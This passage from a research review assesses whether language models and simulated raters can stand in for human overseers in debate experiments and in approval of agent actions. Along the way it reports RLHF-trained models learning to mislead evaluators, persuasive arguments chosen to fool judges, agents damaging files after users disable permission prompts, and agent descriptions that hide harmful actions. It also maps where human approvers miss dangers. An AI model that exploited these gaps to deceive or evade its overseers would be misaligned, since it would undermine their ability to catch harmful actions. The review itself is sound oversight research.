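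A later pilot at the same university had the same problem. People who couldn't program judged arguments about what a piece of code would output, with GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus arguing for each side. The team abandoned the design after two small rounds because the models argued too weakly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many genuine mistakes on hard ones. Tests with human judges won't reveal a protocol's weaknesses if the simulated opponent can't exploit them.

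### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A model judge can match people's accuracy and still be a poor surrogate if its verdicts on individual claims often differ from theirs. In the Covid-19 experiment, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates and people after 70.1%. When Rahman and colleagues gave the model the claims that people had judged, it reached the same verdict as they did in 67.9% of cases.

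That agreement is weaker than it sounds. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The three figures together imply that both were wrong in about 14% of cases. People were wrong in about 30%, and the model was also wrong in fewer than half of those, so anyone who used it to find the claims that mislead people would have missed most of them. Under consultancy, agreement was only 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

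Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about Covid-19. Agreement under consultancy rose to 64.7%. Under debate it stayed about the same, at 66.1%, while the model's accuracy rose to 77–79%. The personas had made the model a more accurate judge than the people it was imitating, which is useful for automatic judging but makes it a less faithful stand-in for those people.

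Human and model judges also differ in confidence. In the experiment with stories, people who judged debates were underconfident in their verdicts, while GPT-4 Turbo was consistently overconfident when given the same transcripts. Swapping the order of the two answers sometimes reversed the model's verdict but left its confidence above 98%. The model also favored longer arguments and sometimes accepted quotations that its instructions told it not to trust. A protocol that sends low-confidence verdicts to a second reviewer would work well with the human judges but badly with this model.

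*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested models on another task, rating debate speeches, and found that some agree with human raters as closely as the raters agree with one another. But the strong models gave lower scores overall than the human raters did. Lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change which speech comes first, but it would change how many speeches reach a fixed passing score.

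Carro and colleagues tried to recreate a specific human fault by instructing models to hold a false prior belief in half of the runs, in line with their human participants. This brought five commercial models down to about 50 to 54% before the debate, fairly close to the human judges' 41%. Debate then raised the human judges by sixteen points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten and GPT-4o by seven, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change.

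The instructions may be part of the problem, since they told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that keeps its false belief might be resisting the arguments as a person would, or it might be following the first instruction. The same prompt also gave opposite results in different models. Among judges that started with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20% correct, while GPT-5.2 went from 17% to 6%.

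### Raters with deliberate faults

An older approach starts with a simulated rater that has the right answers and adds faults in controlled amounts. B-Pref, a robot-learning benchmark that Lee, Smith and colleagues published in 2021, uses a program that compares two short clips of a simulated robot. The program has the clips' true scores and chooses between the clips with the Q-learner's softmax rule, using the scores in place of the Q-values, so a lower β makes its choices less consistent. Researchers can also make it reverse a fixed share of its answers, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which both clips are bad, or call similar clips equal. They can then see which fault harms training most.

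AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator by Dubois, Li and colleagues, replaced human raters of chatbots with language models given a variety of prompts, and reversed a quarter of their choices at random. Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots by several methods, once on simulated ratings and once on human ones, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order both times. Without the random reversals, the simulation didn't reproduce the loss of real quality that occurs when a chatbot is trained too hard against a reward model.

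This is good evidence that a simulated rater can rank training methods, but the simulated rater's errors are easy to handle. If three raters each reverse a quarter of their answers independently, a majority vote is wrong only 16% of the time, and adding more raters reduces the error further. The researcher also chooses the error rate, which stays the same however the chatbot changes.

Real evaluators' error rate changes when the model they judge is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after this training. For the question-answering task, the reward came from either a reward model made for that task or a general one.

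| Task | All answers misjudged, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judging their answers were less accurate than random guessing. People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers weren't necessarily more correct. When a model was rewarded for correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the other models had learned to exploit flaws in the human-based reward.

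A simulated rater fitted to the programming evaluators' judgments from before training would have accepted about 30% of wrong programs, but real evaluators accepted 48% after training. Reversing the simulated rater's verdicts at random can't reproduce this increase, because it depends on what the wrong programs look like. To predict it, a surrogate would need to respond to the same persuasive features as people do, and the comparison of debate verdicts suggests that current models do so only partly.

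### Why more model judges add so little

If one model judge is unreliable, the natural remedy is to use many and average their verdicts. How well this works depends on how often they are wrong together. Suppose k judges have errors of the same size, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ. Averaging them is then as good as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0, 32 judges count as 32. With ρ = 0.48 they count as two, and adding a million more would bring the total to only 2.1.

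Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found a similar degree of overlap. They gave 32 models 3,000 short reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. One hundred people had already answered each question, so the researchers knew how human opinion was divided. When they counted only whether answers were right or wrong, the 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes.

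They also calculated how many randomly chosen people it would take to estimate the division of human opinion as accurately as the whole panel of models did. It would take 2.3, 3.8 or 3.4 people, depending on the task. They extrapolated that an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4, 4.0 or 3.7 people. On a separate set of 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models matched 1.5 people.

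Another measure compares the variety of the models' errors with the variety among people. It gives higher estimates, with the three panels equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. But it doesn't measure accuracy, and adding a judge whose errors differ from the others' can still move the average further from human opinion.

None of these questions involved a debate, so the exact numbers may not carry over to oversight, but the same pattern appears in debate experiments. Taking the majority of three GPT-4 Turbo judgments on each story debate reduced errors by 19%, and adding more votes didn't help. In the study by Carro and colleagues, when human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any protocol they tested. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly with the same procedure,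 so a designer who tested juries only on copies of one model would have rejected the protocol that helped people most.

When Carro and colleagues had three copies of the same model discuss their verdicts and reach a consensus, group accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In discussions that didn't require consensus, a copy that alone held the correct view gave it up 26% of the time, while one that alone held a wrong view corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five different models from 58% to 64%, but these panels also had more varied personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

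Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about choosing panel members. Taking the five or seven most accurate models was never the best choice. Replacing one or two of them with less accurate models that made different errors raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. For someone simulating human overseers, the greater danger is overestimating how precise the results are. A panel of 32 models produces 32,000 verdicts on 1,000 questions. If the 32 verdicts on each question carry only as much information as two independent ones, a margin of error calculated as if all 32,000 were independent will be about four times too small.

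### A judge that follows the rules too well

The clearest comparison with professionals comes from law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions, because the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either remorseful and active in post-war reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the court. The precedent is legally relevant, but how sympathetic the defendant seems should not be.

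GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. It upheld the conviction significantly more often when precedent supported doing so, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The federal judges were swayed by character and showed no significant tendency to follow precedent. The two differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time in that version, while the judges upheld it only about 40% of the time. In an earlier repetition, 91 law students upheld it about 91% of the time, so the model resembled people with legal training but little experience.

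Only about eight judges decided each version, within an hour. They upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent opposed it, an odd result that may be due to chance. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents because the full texts didn't fit into its input. It is an old model by now, but Posner and Saran found largely the same behaviour in many others.

The researchers also tried to make the model more like a judge. When they asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it said that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version of the case. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take this into account, it mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them as irrelevant. Its average distance from the judges' results still fell from 21 to 18 percentage points, because the instruction weakened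 the effect of precedent. Sympathy, which had influenced the judges, still had no effect on the model.

Training on judges' written opinions probably wouldn't solve this. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy when explaining their decision. A language model trained on the reasons people write down may reproduce those reasons better than it reproduces people's behaviour. To learn the effect of sympathy, a surrogate would need records of decisions in cases that differ only in how sympathetic the defendant is.

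### Ranking protocols and finding their weak points

The case for model judges is strongest when the aim is to rank protocols, the differences are large, and the judge lacks information that the debaters have. Under those conditions, the results from the stories and from the experiments of Kenton and colleagues go in the same direction for people and for all but the weakest model. Some faults that would distort an absolute estimate, such as a tendency to give low scores, also leave a ranking unchanged.

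Before anyone relies on such a ranking, an easy check is to have the model answer the questions without a debate. If it does far better than people do, a debate has little room to improve its answers. On the science topics, the commercial models were right 85 to 93% of the time before the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. People were right 41% of the time (by design, about half of them held a false belief). More capable models will fail this check more often, so progress in AI doesn't automatically produce better surrogates for people. A model can also pass the check and still be a poor surrogate, as the models prompted to hold false beliefs show.

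The case against model judges is strongest when the aim is to find the conditions under which people fail, because a search finds whatever fools the judge it runs on. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and no limit on length, it would find that longer arguments win. The researchers who ran the story debates set strict word limits for this reason. They could do so because they already knew about the bias, but a search would exploit an unknown bias just as readily.

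The same study also tested something close to an adversary, a consultant that wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, from which a second model picked the most persuasive. Stronger selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell. In debate, the same selection raised its accuracy. The main human comparison used only arguments picked from 16 versions. It therefore shows that people do better with debate at that level of selection, but not whether stronger selection makes them less accurate with a consultant, as it did GPT-4 Turbo. Testing that would require one more group of human judges, who would see consultants' arguments that had not been selected for persuasiveness.

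## Can simulated approvers show when review stops working?

Simulations can show what would happen if approvers tired at a given rate, but the designers of the published ones chose that rate themselves. Experiments with people confirm that reviewers often miss rare problems. The experiments also show failures that have little to do with tiredness, which the simulations mostly leave out.

Asking the user for permission is a common safeguard in agent software. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found it in 15 of the 21 products they examined. A single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of requests, one for each file the agent writes or command it runs. Nearly all are harmless, but the approver has to keep reading them in case one isn't.

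People doing this kind of work get worse at spotting targets as a session goes on, which psychologists call vigilance decline. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired.

### Why people miss rare targets

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for an object in an image and say whether it is there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when only one image in ten contains one. The same paper puts the highest reported miss rates at 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is only one possible cause. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers also notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare.

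Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such errors, separates two possible causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before they say a target is there. The table shows what happens when an approver's sensitivity stays at 2 and their criterion becomes stricter.

| Criterion | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions refused |
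|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1.1 | 54% | 2% |

If one action in ten is dangerous, the last row has the fewest errors overall, about 7 per 100 actions compared with 16 in the first row. An approver who tries to make as few errors as possible will therefore miss more than half of the dangerous actions. This is a poor strategy only because a missed danger usually does far more harm than a needless refusal.

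*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Approvers seldom get such prompt feedback, so these experiments may overstate the effect for them. Small studies also tended to report larger effects than large ones, which may be a sign of publication bias. But few experiments used targets rarer than one in a hundred, and dangerous commands may be much rarer than that.

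Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. But the researchers recorded mind wandering and could not assign it, so something else, such as low motivation, might cause both the wandering and the misses.

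Mind wandering alone doesn't explain the combined results of Caruso and colleagues very well. If the approver in the first row of the table stopped looking in 30% of cases and let those actions through, they would miss 41% of the dangerous actions and refuse 11% of the harmless ones. In the standard analysis, this would appear as a stricter criterion (0.5) and a drop in sensitivity from 2 to 1.4, but the combined studies show no consistent drop. Both explanations may be partly right, since Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and many of the other experiments did.

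A simulated approver with a shifting criterion would become more careful after encountering a few dangerous actions, while one whose attention switches on and off would keep missing them until something restored its attention. None of these experiments involved reading commands, so researchers would still have to test either version on the approver's own task.

### A fatigue curve, worked through

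Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an approver who supervises a coding agent together with an automated guard. The guard gives each proposed action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run, and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to the approver. The approver's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends only on the number of reviews so far:

r(L) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, L − C))

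L is the number of reviews done and C is the approver's capacity, the number they can do before they begin to tire. With C = 25, reliability is still 1.0 at 25 reviews. At 45 reviews it is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.6, and from 65 reviews on it stays at 0.2.

A dangerous action can get through if the guard fails to escalate it or if a tired approver allows it. Escalating more actions reduces the first failure but increases the second. Turan varied the guard's threshold on a set of 125 actions to find the best balance.

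| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For an approver with a capacity of 25, reviewing 80 of the 125 actions was therefore safer than reviewing all of them. When Turan left out fatigue and weighed only the guard's own mistakes, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

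Turan assumed the curve, a single author labelled the 125 actions, and the study contains no human data, so these numbers are not a finding about people. Turan acknowledges this and claims only the general pattern that, beyond some point, more review makes the system less safe.

Approver fatigue alone does not produce even that pattern. The approver's reliability never falls below 0.2 in the model, so each extra review still has some chance of catching a dangerous action. If the guard chose actions at random, more review would therefore always be better. Escalating 64% of actions would let through about 59% of the dangerous ones, and escalating all of them would let through about 52%. Less review works better in Turan's simulation because the guard's scores contain some information, so it can filter out harmless actions that would otherwise tire the approver before a dangerous one arrives.

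The order of the actions matters too. The 52% assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly through the session. Turan's figure for full escalation is 57%, which suggests that more of the dangerous actions came late, when the approver was tired.

The simulation also doesn't reflect how rare dangerous requests are in practice. The set deliberately consisted mostly of hard cases, and Turan counted 83 of its 125 actions as dangerous. A real approver sees mostly harmless requests and, judging by the search experiments, might miss many dangerous ones well before the 25th review. Turan notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the true failure rates would probably be higher than the simulated ones.

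### How fast does reliability really fall?

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assumed a gentler decline. Their system, FALCON, decides whether an AI classifier or a human expert should label each image, taking into account how many images the expert has already done. The simulated expert improves briefly while warming up, then gets worse along an S-shaped curve. The researchers based the curve's shape on the psychology of fatigue and skill learning and drew its parameters from preset ranges.

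The table compares Turan's curve with one of their examples, applied to a session of 100 cases.

| Reviews done | Turan, C = 25 | Zhang and colleagues, one example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 65 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

For comparison with real people, Zhang and colleagues used a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms. Across 100 consecutive readings, the share of abnormalities they caught fell from 78% to 66%. The data showed no warm-up phase, so they don't support that part of the assumed curve. The check was also limited because no radiologist worked with FALCON; the researchers instead applied the radiologists' decline to a simulated expert labelling a different set of medical images.

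The mammogram figures would change Turan's conclusion considerably. If reliability fell in a straight line from 0.78 to 0.66, an approver who reviewed everything would catch about 72% of evenly spread dangerous actions. An approver who never tired would catch 78% of those they saw. Suppose the guard lets a share x of the dangerous actions run without review. Even if this kept the approver completely fresh, the two policies would break even when

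(1 − x) × 0.78 = 0.72

which gives x = 0.08. A guard that overlooked more than about 8% of the dangerous actions would do more harm than full escalation. Under Turan's curve, a guard could overlook far more and still come out ahead, because a tired approver catches so little.

FALCON's benefits also depend on how much people tire. In simulations with normal or rapid fatigue, dividing the images between the expert and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one. It brought no improvement when the simulated expert stayed accurate throughout.

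Turan knows of no fatigue curve measured on people who review agents' actions. Content moderators and security analysts do similar work, and timed records of their decisions could be a starting point. A fitted model would also have to account for recovery during rest. Zhang and colleagues assume that people recover fully between sessions but not at all within one, while Turan's simulated approver never recovers.

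### What people do with permission prompts

Practitioners describe something like fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, one of whom said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". They then surveyed 115 people, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

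These answers are self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. In the Anthropic study described earlier, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command, compared with the 48% here who say they read carefully. The two groups did different work in different settings, but the gap is a reason not to fit a surrogate to survey answers alone.

Attention also depends on the request. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Some interviewees pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. Turan's approver treats the fortieth request the same way whether it would read a file or erase a disk. A more realistic approver would skim the request to read a file and might stop at the request to erase a disk.

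*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how a model based only on the number of prompts can go wrong. In its experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group first chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

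| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model reviews first | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The group with the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions. Turan's curve with a capacity of 25 predicts no misses in a session this short, and with a lower capacity it would predict that requiring approval for every action works worst. A designer relying on such a surrogate would have had no reason to expect the standing rules to do worst.

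People with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. The experiment doesn't show why they approved so readily. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

Some approvals were probably deliberate. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested but low-risk action. The difference remains without that action, with approval rates of 32% for the first group and 61% for the group with standing rules. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, this group still differed reliably in blocking from the group that approved everything, but not from the group with AI review. The session also had only 18 actions,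 so it can't show what happens after a hundred.

In everyday use, people can also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing file access, many of which involved lost or damaged data. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, for example by showing the command that would start a script but not what the script would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

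People seldom post about a prompt that worked, so these counts can't measure how often review fails. They do show two failures that a fatigue curve leaves out. The more common one is that people turn the prompts off, which a simulated approver would miss if it could get tired but couldn't disable them. The other is that some prompts don't show what an action will do, which can mislead even an alert approver.

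### Language models as approvers

Whether a prompt contains enough information is easier to study by simulation. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) asked 15 recent language models to approve or refuse 34 requests from an AI agent. Of these, 23 differed harmfully from what the user wanted, and 11 looked similar but were harmless. The models saw each request either as the agent described it or on a card that separate, trusted software generated from the action itself.

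The models refused 30% of the harmful requests with only the agent's description and 98% with the card. Refusal rates for individual models rose from between 13% and 52% to between 90% and 100%.

The card also raised the rate of false denials, meaning refusals of harmless requests, from zero to 16%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 39%. Most of the increase came from placeholder text that the test materials used in place of a real message. The models gave the placeholder as their reason in 88 of the 103 false denials, and without those the rate would have been about 2%.

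These results apply directly to products that use a language model as the approver. They are much weaker evidence about people, as Kodathala and colleagues stress. Each model judged every request separately, so the results can't show how a long session affects concentration. A person might not read the same card if it were the eightieth they had seen that day.

To study fatigue, the researchers used a simpler simulated approver, which became more likely to approve with each prompt in a session of ten tasks. When the system asked about every action, 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with 62% when it asked about none. When it asked only about payment amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the system allowed without asking.

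Fewer prompts therefore helped by only four points here, compared with fifteen in Turan's example. The ranking of the policies changed under other assumptions about fatigue, so Kodathala and colleagues treat the result as a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions. They interpret it to mean that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

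In at least one case in the comparison between descriptions and cards, the agent described a harmful request and a harmless one in exactly the same words. No approver, however alert, could tell the two apart from the description, so this result doesn't depend on how well a model imitates a person. A designer can look for such pairs before recruiting participants. If any exist, the prompt has to change, whatever the true fatigue curve looks like.

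## When does a surrogate give the wrong answer?

A surrogate may fail under a condition that people would handle well, so the search turns up a weakness that people don't have. It may also handle a condition under which people fail, so the search misses a real weakness. No amount of searching corrects the second error, and searching makes the first worse, because a search for the worst result favours conditions where the surrogate exaggerates the harm.

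### Four measures of fidelity

Researchers can measure a surrogate's fidelity in at least four ways: how well it predicts a person's next choice, whether its behaviour varies as much as behaviour does between people, whether a changed condition affects it as it affects people, and whether it fails in the same rare situations as people do. A good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

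In an invented set of records, approvers reviewed 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them dangerous. They approved every harmless request and refused 90% of the dangerous ones, except for 20 that came straight after ten false alarms, of which they refused only four. A surrogate has learned everything except this effect of false alarms.

| Measure | People | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Next choices predicted correctly | 99.90% is the best possible | 99.89% |
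| Usual refusal rates of the less careful and more careful halves | 85% and 95% | 85% and 95% |
| Extra refusals after a clearer warning | 4 points | 4 points |
| Dangerous requests approved after ten false alarms | 80% | 10% |

Out of 100,000 predictions, the surrogate gets only 12 more wrong than the best possible model, and its average loss per choice is less than 0.0003 higher. But a designer who used it to test whether false alarms make approvers careless would get an answer that is off by 70 percentage points.

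A model can score well at predicting the next choice but behave poorly when it runs on its own, as Namazova and colleagues found with Centaur. A stress test depends mainly on the last two rows of the table.

### Responses to a changed condition

The largest test of the third measure used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, gave three small language models the participants' profiles and asked how each person would respond with and without one of 11 messages. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual responses were off by 24 to 26 points, nearly matching simple regressions fitted to human data (23 to 24). But their estimates of a message's effect were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions.

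Choosing the most realistic version of a surrogate can make its predictions of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents to the prompt, all three models predicted individuals better, but their errors about effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. In one comparison, the error in the predicted effect on people's actions rose from 8 to 44 points.

This is partly because the models tied actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation between the two was 0.11 in people and 0.39 in one of the models. A surrogate approver with this fault would refuse whatever it distrusted, but the clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues did not.

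These were cheap models, and two of the three date from 2024. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested much newer ones on how people react when an AI disagrees with them, which is closer to oversight. It took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had models write the user's next message. The table shows how often that message disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's view.

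| Author of the reply | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The Claude models replied to a smaller sample of about 200 conversations, in which real users' rates were 21.2% and 9.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far too often but, like people, did so more after a challenge. GPT-6 Luna was closer to people's overall rate, but a challenge made no difference to how often it pushed back.

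GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken claim, real users objected 12% of the time and GPT-6 Luna objected 58% of the time, sometimes by correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. If a designer used GPT-6 Luna as a simulated overseer to test whether an AI system could win approval by agreeing with an overseer's mistakes, it would catch many cases that real overseers would miss.

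Huang's evidence is weak in places because the conversations weren't randomly assigned to challenge or endorsement, and language models judged both the pushback and who was right. If restating a request ("I meant ...") counts as pushback, the finding that GPT-6 Luna doesn't react to challenges no longer holds, but the model is still sensitive to correctness.

Changing the experimental condition can also change the person the model imagines. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model fills in the missing details about him, and may imagine a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language but someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The experiment then compares different people, so a difference in satisfaction may not come from the coaching.

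To check whether the simulated populations differ between conditions, researchers ask the simulated people about something the condition could not have changed, such as their ethnicity. If the answers differ between conditions, so do the populations. Lin and colleagues found such differences in several families of models. Adding details to the persona reduced the problem when the details were relevant to the experiment, but less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

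Someone testing approval prompts could run into the same problem. A prompt full of technical detail might lead the model to simulate an expert, and the prompt would then appear to make people more careful.

### Simulated users and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the place of the simulated customer in a standard test of customer-service agents. The people and the simulators worked on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The paper's index of similarity to people averages six scores, which cover style, the information given, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate, and ratings of the agent. One group of people scored 92.7 on average when compared with another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

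The simulators were easier to serve than people because they gave more information at the start, stayed polite and complained less. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A developer who tested only with simulators could overestimate the agent's completion rate by about 14 percentage points.

The simulated users also gave more favourable ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by more than half the length of the scale. However, it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task had succeeded. Lowering all of its ratings by a fixed amount would therefore correct some and make others worse.

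More capable models didn't reliably imitate people better. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, and the much stronger GPT-5 scored 72.4. Among model families, only OpenAI's GPT series showed a reliable link between general ability and similarity to people. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote one model's prompt to correct the faults they had found. On 50 tasks, some features became more human-like, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

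Simulated users can resemble real users on average and still vary too little. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, May 2026) compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

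On their measure, 0 means identical distributions. Two sets of real users with similar coding goals were 0.028 apart, while the best simulator was 0.246 away from real users. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411, and the best simulator had trained on data that overlapped with the test. About half of the gap came from real users' behaviours that simulators lacked, and about half from behaviours that real users didn't show. Increasing model size alone didn't close the gap, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model came closer to real users than a 70-billion-parameter one.

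Most of the simulators behaved similarly, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it seems. A mixture of two that behaved differently was closer to real users than either was alone.

How closely a simulator seems to match people also depends on how researchers describe behaviour. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations, every simulator looked close to people. They attribute this to shared words and topics, which are weak evidence of how someone behaves.

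An average can also hide a failure that affects one group of people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and a second model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. For customers who later bought, the simulated messages averaged only 0.09 steps closer to buying than the real ones. For those who didn't, the gap was 0.40 steps, and the simulator expressed resistance about half as often as the real customers did (13.5% against 25.1%).

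Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. The average error fell to about a fifth, but mainly because the simulator now made buyers too reluctant. The difference in error between the two groups hardly changed. Anyone who checked only the average would have concluded the new prompt had solved the problem.

Chen points out that most studies of simulated users can't detect this failure because they pay people to pursue a given goal. Someone assigned to book a flight never decides they no longer want one. The same is true of the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study, so even their human benchmark leaves out people who give up. Approvers give up by switching off the prompts, as did many of the users whose reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

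### Conditions outside the data

Covariate shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which researchers use the model. An adversary creates this shift by looking for unusual sessions that increase the error rate.

Suppose the recorded sessions contained between zero and five false alarms, and the share of dangerous requests that people missed rose steadily from 5% to 15% over that range. A surrogate that continues the straight line predicts 65% at thirty false alarms, and the adversary will choose thirty because the predicted miss rate is highest there. The recorded sessions are equally compatible with very different outcomes: the real miss rate may level off at 20%, or people may stop reading after fifteen false alarms and miss every dangerous request.

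*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found that flexible models are more prone to this problem. It compared two economic theories of how people choose between gambles with two machine-learning methods. The machine-learning methods predicted slightly better for most groups of participants when the training and test data came from the same group. On new groups, their errors varied more than the theories' errors and could be much larger. When all the groups had faced the same gambles, the theories and the machine-learning methods did about equally well. The machine-learning methods therefore seem to have had more trouble with new gambles than with new people. This matters for stress-testing because an adversary's task is to produce new situations.

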